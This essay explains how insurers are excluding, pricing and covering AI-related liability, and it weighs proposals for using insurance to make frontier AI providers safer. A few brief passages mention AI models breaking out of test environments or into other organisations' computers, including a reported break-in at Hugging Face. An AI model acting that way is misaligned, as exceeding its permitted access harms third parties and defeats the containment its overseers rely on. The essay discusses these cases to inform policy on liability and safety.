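Most American general liability insurers start from standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. An insurer can attach one to a policy, write its own version or do nothing.

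- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and copying someone's work in an advertisement.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. A shop whose AI-written advertisement defamed a competitor would lose its cover, but it would still have cover if its chatbot's bad advice injured a customer.
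- CG 35 08 goes with a separate policy for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. A builder might need that policy if a balcony collapsed a year after the job ended.

All three exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines this as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but a camera system that rejects faulty parts on a production line is harder to classify, since an insurer could call a rejection a response.

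The phrase "arising out of" may cause more trouble than the definition. Suppose a contractor uses AI only to estimate the materials for a roof. If the roof later leaks, the insurer could argue that the damage arose partly out of the estimate. Rosanes (2026) points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the exclusion depends on a connection to AI, not on how much of the work AI did.

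In the Chicago example, the repair agent wrote messages to tenants, so it was generative AI. If the landlord's policy included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay the tenant's $2 million. The landlord could recover at most $60,000 from the software company, which would leave it $1.94 million short. The tenant would bear any part of that shortfall the landlord couldn't pay.

The landlord might reply that the injury arose out of a leaking boiler. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* notes, but they don't always agree on what is unclear. For example, many general liability policies exclude injuries from "pollutants". In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court held that this exclusion did not apply to carbon monoxide from a building's faulty furnace, because it was meant for traditional environmental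 pollution, but in 2013 Minnesota's applied a similar exclusion to carbon monoxide from a boiler. Courts could split over the new AI exclusions in the same way. No leading case had tested them by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

### Broader exclusions

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies (which cover people who manage employee benefits). Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The exclusion would therefore apply to a bank's fraud detector and probably an email spam filter, even if they don't generate text.

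The exclusion also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so it can apply even when the policyholder didn't use AI. It extends to a company's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from AI, and to inadequate policies on AI. Suppose a law firm relies on an expert's report without realising that a chatbot invented some of the figures. The firm's insurer could refuse the resulting negligence claim even if no lawyer there had ever used AI.

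Few large businesses could be sure that wording this broad wouldn't apply to them. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers want policies that their clients will buy, but his concern is reasonable, because a customer that can't tell what its policy covers may pay for protection it doesn't have.

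Insurers also have a reasonable argument for exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without the exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. A restaurant that uses AI to write its menus, for example, might prefer a policy with an AI exclusion to having no cover when a customer slips on a wet floor.

### How far the exclusions have spread

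Insurers usually file new policy wording with state regulators. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed for the ISO exclusions or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

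The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By 31 July it had found 4,078 state filing records, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. Minnesota was the only state without any.

These figures count filings, which give an insurer permission to use an exclusion. The insurer may then attach it to every policy, a few or none. One insurer can also account for dozens of records by filing in many states. The counts therefore don't show that the exclusion is already on thousands of policies, although it may be. They could also understate the trend, because they leave out specialist insurers that don't have to file their wording.

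In July Lam did not know how many insurers were using the ISO forms. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Most carriers are silent on AI* that two months later most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. His company sells cover to replace what the exclusions remove, so he had a reason to expect a large market.

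Competition may slow the adoption of AI exclusions, because an insurer that excludes AI could lose customers to one that doesn't, especially now that so many businesses use it. Some insurers may keep the risk and charge more. Companies will learn a lot about how insurers treat AI from their next few renewals, though a small firm without a risk manager may depend on its broker to notice a new exclusion.

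### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers instead offer cover that names AI. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC added such cover to seven of its product lines. Others sell separate AI policies, which differ mainly in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays.

#### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re, a German company and one of the world's largest reinsurers (insurers of other insurers), has covered the performance of AI products since 2018. The seller of an AI product promises customers a certain level of accuracy. Munich Re examines the product, estimates how likely it is to fall short, and agrees to cover the seller's payments to customers if it does. CSIS gives the example of an AI tool for screening mortgages.

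Suppose the seller promises that the tool will misjudge no more than 2% of applications, and agrees to pay the lender $4,000 for each mistake above that limit. The lender processes 10,000 applications and finds 300 mistakes. That is 100 more than the promised limit, so the seller owes $400,000, which Munich Re covers.

A guarantee of this kind can pay quickly because nobody has to prove negligence. But the two sides need a measurable definition of a mistake. A lender eventually learns which borrowers stop paying, whereas it would be much harder to agree on the error rate of a chatbot that discusses people's marriages. The guarantee also protects the lender, and does not by itself compensate a family wrongly refused a mortgage.

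#### Armilla and the Lloyd's insurers

Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, launched a liability policy in April 2025. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market for unusual risks, bear the losses. Armilla tests the customer's model before offering cover, and the policy can pay legal costs and damages if the model later performs worse than expected.

At the launch, the company gave the example of a chatbot whose answers were 95% correct when Armilla tested it but only 85% correct later. A single wrong answer is not enough for a claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had given him false information about a discount. To claim under a policy like this, Air Canada would have had to show that the chatbot was performing worse than expected.

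This condition protects the insurer from paying for errors that everyone knew would happen, but it could leave the customer with a serious gap in cover. If the hospital's summariser misses one allergy in 10,000 records, as the tests predicted, the affected patient can still sue.

#### AIUC and its audit standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up founded in 2025, links insurance directly to an audit. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Co-founder Rune Kvist previously worked at Anthropic.

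To obtain an AIUC-1 certificate, a company has an independent auditor examine its policies and controls. Testers also attack the company's AI agent to find failures such as invented answers, leaked data and harmful actions. The certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance based on AIUC-1.

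The seller of the Chicago repair agent might want AIUC-1 certification. Testers who sent the agent reports of various emergencies could well have found that it mistook a carbon monoxide alarm for a low-battery warning. Quarterly tests would also catch some faults that appeared after an update. However, AIUC writes the standard and earns money when companies buy insurance based on it, so it has some reason to keep the standard achievable. The insurers that pay the claims have more reason to want it strict.

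#### Who can buy these policies

Testudo takes a lighter approach than AIUC and advertises that its policy involves no invasive, time-consuming audits. It insures businesses that use other companies' generative AI against claims including injury, property damage, copyright infringement and financial loss from wrong answers. Big I, an association of insurance agents, reports that Testudo would not at first insure companies that develop AI models or customise them for sale.

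Coverage limits are still low. According to CSIS, the new products offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be more than enough for the landlord or the hospital in these examples, but a provider facing thousands of claims could use it up quickly.

Small firms may also struggle to find a suitable policy. Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy for contractors from "admitted" insurers, which are licensed by the state and normally backed by a state fund if they fail. By contrast, customers could already buy cyber insurance when insurers excluded hacking from general liability policies.

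These products have little public claims history, so it is hard to judge how readily the insurers will pay. A customer should check what triggers payment, since a policy that pays only when performance declines is very different from one that pays whenever bad advice injures somebody.

### Why AI losses are hard to price

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which compared generative AI with nine conditions for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, because insurers cannot estimate how often losses will happen, cannot put a ceiling on the largest loss, and know far less than their customers about how those customers use AI.

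#### Too few past losses

AI insurers have few claims to study, while car insurers can study millions of accidents. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record how often a system worked properly.

Even a fairly large insurer would be slow to learn whether audits reduce losses. Suppose it covers 1,000 audited companies and 1,000 unaudited ones, and an audit lowers the yearly chance of a loss from 2% to 1.5%. The insurer would expect about 15 claims a year from the first group and 20 from the second, but luck alone could easily produce or hide a gap that small. It would need roughly 11,000 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer that offers a discount for an audit is therefore relying mainly on its own judgement.

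Lawsuits give insurers some warning of AI losses. The number of American cases involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo. But the starting number was very low, and many of the cases concern copyright or patents. A count of lawsuits also doesn't show how many the claimants will win or how much they will receive.

#### Changing models and hidden uses

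What little evidence insurers have goes out of date quickly. An insurer normally sets a premium for a year, during which the provider may replace the model several times. The customer can also start using the same model for something new. A law firm that starts by summarising emails with AI may be drafting contracts with it six months later, without telling its insurer.

Customers usually know more about these risks than the insurer does, which can drive careful companies out of the market. Suppose half the applicants have a 1% chance of a $5 million loss and the other half have a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the average premium of about $167,000. Many of the careful companies leave, because the right premium for their own risk is only $83,000. The insurer is left with mostly risky customers and must raise the premium towards $250,000. Economists call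 this adverse selection. Insurers can reduce it by requiring an audit or asking better questions, and Beazley now asks applicants in detail how they manage AI.

#### One failure, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A fire in a bakery in Boston doesn't make a fire in a Denver bookshop any more likely. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one bad update could harm many of them on the same day.

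Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss, and collects $167 million in premiums. It expects 20 claims costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will pay between $60 million and $145 million in about 19 years out of 20, and the premiums will cover that.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on one model, which has a 2% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in a typical year and owes $5 billion, or 30 years of premiums, when the model fails. To be sure of paying, it would need about $4.8 billion in reserve. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each customer would have to pay about $240,000 more, bringing the total to well over twice the original premium.

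The risk lies between these two cases. A flaw in a model might ruin medical summaries but have no effect on marketing copy. Insurers can also limit their total payments for one event, or limit how many of their customers use the same model. Limiting customers this way is difficult when a few providers dominate the market and businesses may not know which model is inside the software they buy.

An insurer normally passes part of a very large risk to reinsurers. This helps less when many insurers have customers that depend on the same model, because if it fails, those insurers would all claim from the reinsurers at once. A single AI failure might also lead to claims under several kinds of policy, such as injury claims under general liability policies, customers' claims under professional policies and shareholder claims under directors' policies.

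Even one customer can produce many related claims. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves a whole production run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. The manufacturer and its insurer may then argue about whether this is one event or thousands. If it is one, a single deductible and limit may apply. If it is thousands, the manufacturer could have to pay a deductible on each claim, which might leave the insurer with very little to pay.

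### What frontier providers have

Correlated losses are worst for the companies that supply the models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could not afford to pay for an AI provider's mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*.

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Another source said the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the multibillion-dollar claims against the company.

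OpenAI has therefore considered self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for losses. It has also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Its job notice for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* lists evaluating a captive among the duties. A captive can make a company save regularly for future claims, and can sometimes buy cover directly from reinsurers. Unless the captive buys that cover, the loss stays with OpenAI and its investors.

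Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026: *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026: *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies tend to list every possible danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. But it is consistent with the low limits that insurers offer.

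Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). But the company is rich enough to pay for ordinary lawsuits itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, more than 80 times the settlement and thousands of times the limits of the new AI policies.

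None of that money is reserved for people Anthropic's models might injure, and the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It has also given some indemnities without a cap. A catastrophe that led to many claims at once could make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money when it needed to pay the victims.

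## Whether insurers can make AI providers safer

An insurer that has to pay for an AI company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Some scholars therefore think insurers could do part of a regulator's job. Sceptics reply that insurance often makes companies more careless, and that insurance against hacking has done little to make computers more secure.

### What insurers can do to reduce risk

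Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, made the best-known optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers often have better information about risk than public agencies, and that competition pushes them to use it. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, describes the methods insurers use. An insurer of AI providers could:

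- charge less if a provider cuts its test environments off from the internet;
- make the policy conditional on certain precautions, and refuse to pay if the provider lied about them;
- send specialists to inspect the provider's controls and suggest better ones;
- refuse to insure a provider at all, which would force it to stop work if the law required insurance;
- pay for research into the causes of losses, as American car insurers do through an institute that crash-tests cars.

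An insurer can offer a discount for a precaution and let each company decide whether the precaution is worth the cost, whereas a regulator usually has to decide whether every company must take it.

Steam boilers are a classic example. They exploded often in the nineteenth century, and a factory owner with one boiler had little chance of learning why. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured. The inspectors saw so many boilers that they could recognise dangerous faults, and owners had to fix those faults to keep their cover. The company now belongs to Munich Re, which also insures the performance of AI products.

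Insurers can also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter protects other people's cars too. The owner gets only part of the benefit. An insurer with many customers in the area gets much more of it, and some insurers gave owners a 20% discount for installing one. Safety research is similar, because an AI company's competitors can often use the results.

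### Moral hazard

The main difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of owing $5 million because its record summariser leaves something out. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. For $30,000 a year, a pharmacist could check every summary for missing allergies, which would halve the risk and save an average of $50,000 a year. An uninsured hospital would have a good financial reason to pay for the pharmacist.

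A fully insured hospital with a fixed premium would save nothing by paying for these checks. If it had to bear 20% of any loss, it would save $10,000, which is less than the pharmacist costs. The insurer could cut the premium by $50,000 for hospitals that do the checks, or refuse to cover hospitals that don't. It could also pay for the pharmacist and still save $20,000. But these solutions work only if the insurer can find out whether the pharmacist is checking the summaries.

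At best, the insurer in this example gets the hospital to do what it would have done without insurance. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies were already taking too little care. He thinks frontier AI providers are taking too little care because they are racing for market share, each would like its competitors to pay for safety research, their founders tend to be optimistic, and a large enough accident could cost more than a provider owns.

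Trout expects insurers to make less difference when the victims are the company's own customers, who can avoid a product with a bad reputation. He expects them to make more difference when an accident hurts strangers, as when a model under test breaks into another company's computers. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that sells AI insurance linked to an audit, though he did this research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it.

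### The record of cyber insurance

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are prominent sceptics of regulation by insurance. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Competition among insurers can therefore work against safety. A company can look for an undemanding insurer, as it can for a lenient auditor, although the insurer will eventually have to pay the claims.

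Cyber insurance is the closest test so far. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but did little to strengthen security.

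They give several reasons for this. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can record that a company uses multi-factor authentication but miss the old accounts where nobody switched it on. Most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same premium as before.

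Insurers also failed to predict a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's follow-up, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often try to reduce their customers' legal liability instead of the danger. For example, insurers often provided the lawyers who told investigators not to write down their findings after a data breach.

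Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers have largely agreed on a few controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. He also thinks that even crudely priced premiums have some value. If an AI provider's premium rises with the scale of its business, the provider has a reason to expand more slowly until it can show that its products are safe.

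The improvements show that insurers can learn to check a customer's controls, but not that insured companies suffer fewer attacks as a result. Crude pricing also doesn't reward a careful provider over a careless one of the same size. Progress was slow, too. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and says that even then it lacked the means to verify what customers said about their controls.

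AI insurers have one advantage in that they can test a model before it causes a loss. Trout points out that attacking a live AI system to find its weaknesses is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant. But these tests have the same limits as an auditor's. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports and audits now, partly because insurers need the data too. Trout also supports transparency laws, so the two sides disagree less about the next step than about what insurers could achieve afterwards.

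### When a company cannot pay

The best-known problem that insurance corrects is that of the judgment-proof company, which cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem's effect on safety in 1986. A company can lose no more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than that.

Suppose an AI provider has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the provider would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its expected liability is only 0.1% of that, or $50 million a year.

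A set of precautions would cost $200 million a year and halve the risk. This would save society $500 million a year on average, so the precautions are worth buying. But the provider would save only $25 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

Now suppose the law requires the provider to carry $100 billion of insurance. The insurance and the provider's own assets would together make $150 billion available for damages. If the premium falls when the risk does, halving the risk saves the provider $25 million in expected losses and $50 million in premiums. The total of $75 million is three times the saving without insurance but still far less than $200 million.

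| Money available for damages | Expected liability per year | Private saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (the provider's assets) | $50 million | $25 million |
| $150 billion (with $100 billion of insurance) | $150 million | $75 million |
| $400 billion (with $350 billion of insurance) | $400 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion (with $950 billion of insurance) | $1 billion | $500 million |

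The provider would need $350 billion of cover to break even on the precautions. If the insurer didn't notice the precautions and kept the premium the same, the provider would save only $25 million, however much insurance it had. The table also leaves out the insurer's expenses and the return its investors would demand for taking such a large risk.

Some evidence suggests that required cover changes behaviour. Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a Texas rule that made oil and gas companies guarantee they could pay for environmental damage. About 6% of producers soon left the market, most of them small and many with poor environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply. However, the sums were tiny compared with those in an AI catastrophe, and regulators already knew how to recognise a leaking oil well.

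### Proposals for frontier AI

Each proposal in the table is meant to make companies take into account harm that others might otherwise bear, but only some provide money for the victims.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who pays beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's compulsory insurance | The government sets the minimum cover | The provider until its money runs out, then the victims, unless rivals or the state share the cost |
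| European Parliament's 2020 resolution | The law fixes maximum compensation | The victims, unless they have a claim under another law |
| Weil's punitive damages after near misses | Judges and juries, within constitutional limits | The victims of a full catastrophe |
| Trout's nuclear model | Lawmakers set the insurance requirement | The state, in return for fees it charges beforehand |

#### Compulsory insurance

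Weil, the law professor who criticised letting AI companies hire their own auditors, wants the government to require liability insurance instead. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were financially sound. Insurers would assess the AI companies using their own specialists or outside evaluators.

Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company, not a particular model. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment. An insurer would charge more for risks it couldn't evaluate, so a provider could lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. Weil thinks a provider that couldn't afford the premium for its plans should slow down or change them.

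The strongest objection is that an insurer can also be unable to pay for the harm. An insurer with $20 billion could not pay a $100 billion claim, so it would have little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about a catastrophe that size. Weil accepts this and would limit the insurance requirement to losses that private insurers can pay. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

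That last reply is only partly convincing. Stronger containment would probably have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026 and could prevent something much worse. But a provider might reduce its insurance claims mainly by stopping its chatbot from giving bad medical advice, which would not keep a thief from copying the model's weights.

Trout would do almost the reverse and require insurance mainly for catastrophes. He thinks insurers have the most reason to study causes and inspect their customers when risks are rare and severe, because they cannot rely on many small premiums to balance out the losses. He prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The major AI providers would insure one another and could not switch to a more lenient insurer. He would not let a provider meet the requirement through an insurer it wholly owns, because that insurer would not be independent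 enough to challenge the provider.

The members of a mutual would be the companies that are racing each other, and they might agree to be lenient. Trout replies that each member would have to help pay for the others' accidents. He suggests that if the companies did not form a mutual voluntarily, the government could require insurers to offer the cover through a joint pool.

Any of these arrangements would need far more money than current AI insurance policies provide. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising some of it from investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments from the AI company. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards compensation.

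AI providers' combined annual payments would be an estimated 10% to 14% of the fund. If five companies paid $10 million each, the fund would hold roughly $350 million to $500 million. That would help after a moderate accident but would cover at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The companies and investors would also have to agree on what counts as an AI disaster, which is harder to measure than the strength of an earthquake.

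Compulsory insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that if a provider is not legally responsible for an accident, its insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to prevent it. Trout favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that insurers would concentrate on preventing harm instead of arguing about negligence. He cites the workers' compensation laws that American states passed in the 1910s, which made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machines may explain much of that fall.

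Stricter liability is supposed to protect people whom AI could harm, but Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could greatly increase what they pay, directly or indirectly, to insure against injury. They would be worse off if the improvement in safety were worth less than the added cost.

#### The European Parliament's plan

The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance in a resolution of October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft limited total compensation from one operation of a system to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses.

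These limits might have worked for a delivery robot that knocked somebody over, but if a faulty system had injured 100 people, the €2 million would have come to €20,000 each. The best argument for low, fixed limits is that insurers can price and sell such cover, so some victims would be more certain of getting paid. The Parliament opposed using an EU public fund to fill gaps in insurance. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and it later withdrew the directive, so the Parliament's plan never became law.

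#### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil would deal differently with catastrophes that no company or insurer could pay for, by having courts award punitive damages against a provider when a smaller accident reveals that it had risked a much larger one. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article, argues that current American law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award such damages.

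The earlier example shows how this would work. The provider can pay for $50 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so other people bear the remaining $950 billion. At a 0.1% yearly chance, the expected cost to them is $950 million a year. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident that the provider survives. The court would set the punitive damages at:

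$950 million ÷ 0.05 = $19 billion

The provider would then expect to pay $950 million a year in punitive damages. If precautions costing $200 million halved the risk of both kinds of accident, the provider would save $475 million in expected punitive damages and $25 million in ordinary liability. The precautions would now be worth buying, and the provider would have to pay the $19 billion only if a near miss occurred.

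The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a near miss were 1%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the provider could pay. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find. Weil concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that punitive damages would not work for dangers that give no warning. He also accepts that liability alone won't produce enough safety research, because each company would still prefer to rely on its competitors' work.

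Even after a clear near miss, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might count as a near miss, but experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about that chance, and the damages would vary by the same factor.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. If a break-in caused $10 million in losses, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $100 million, far less than $19 billion. The best counterargument is that the Court upheld a much higher ratio in 1993, partly because of the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused. A legislature could tell courts to consider potential harm, but judges might still strike down awards as large as Weil's approach requires.

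#### The nuclear model

Trout thinks the United States has already solved a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of reactors to arrange compensation before an accident happens. It also limits how much they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how it pays for harm to the public:

1. Each power plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
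2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever it happened. That adds $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those contributions brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more money. The Act does not specify where it would come from.

Owners make the second and third payments only after an accident, and they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years.

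The private insurance is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a plant with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million, the most for any accident under the Price-Anderson Act. No accident has yet drawn on the reactor owners' shared fund.

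Trout also argues that insurers judged the danger better than the government did. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. The rate of serious incidents has since fallen to less than a tenth of what it was, which Trout partly credits to insurers' inspections and safety ratings. But American reactors also have a public regulator that can shut them down, so insurers were not the only ones pressing for safety.

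The main objection to Price-Anderson is that its limit on liability subsidises the nuclear industry. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Price-Anderson would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can rely on some compensation under the law, while an ordinary lawsuit might bankrupt the owner and leave victims with less.

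Copying the limit for AI could make providers less careful. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than reactors, so each would have to promise more. Six companies would each have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the $16.3 billion. The provider in the example would then risk losing $2.6 billion in a catastrophe instead of its entire $50 billion. Even if its premium for the first $500 million fell in proportion to the risk, halving the risk would save it only about $1.6 million a year.

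Lawmakers could keep the shared fund without limiting what the company at fault owes. Under a proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), other AI companies would pay only for catastrophic losses that the company responsible could not afford. Each company would then have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety technology with them. A careful company might reasonably object to paying for a reckless one, but it might also be better able than a government inspector to recognise recklessness.

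#### The state as insurer of last resort

A government may end up paying for a catastrophe even if it has not promised to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. This delayed large building projects, because banks would not lend without insurance. Congress then agreed to share the cost of future attacks with insurers. The programme covers up to $100 billion of losses a year.

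*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with private insurers paying first and the government covering losses too large for them. CSIS wants one introduced in stages. One objection is that companies take less care if they expect a rescue. Supporters answer that AI companies may expect one anyway, and that a government that promises one in advance can demand security measures, information and payment in return.

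The payment could be the most useful part. Suppose the provider with $50 billion in assets and $100 billion of insurance also had to buy government cover for the remaining $850 billion. At a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, a fair fee would be $850 million a year. If the government halved the fee when the provider halved the risk, the provider would save $425 million on top of the earlier $75 million, which would give it a strong reason to spend $200 million on precautions. Because the provider would pay the fee in advance, it would have this incentive even for a disaster so large that no court could award damages afterwards.

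The fee would have to depend on how dangerous the provider's work was. Under Price-Anderson, the government based its fees on a plant's power output, so a careful owner paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size. Trout proposes spending AI fees on safety research, but someone would still have to estimate the risk to set them. If officials set the fee ten times too low, at $85 million, halving the risk would save the provider about $118 million in total, so the $200 million precautions would again cost the provider more than they saved.
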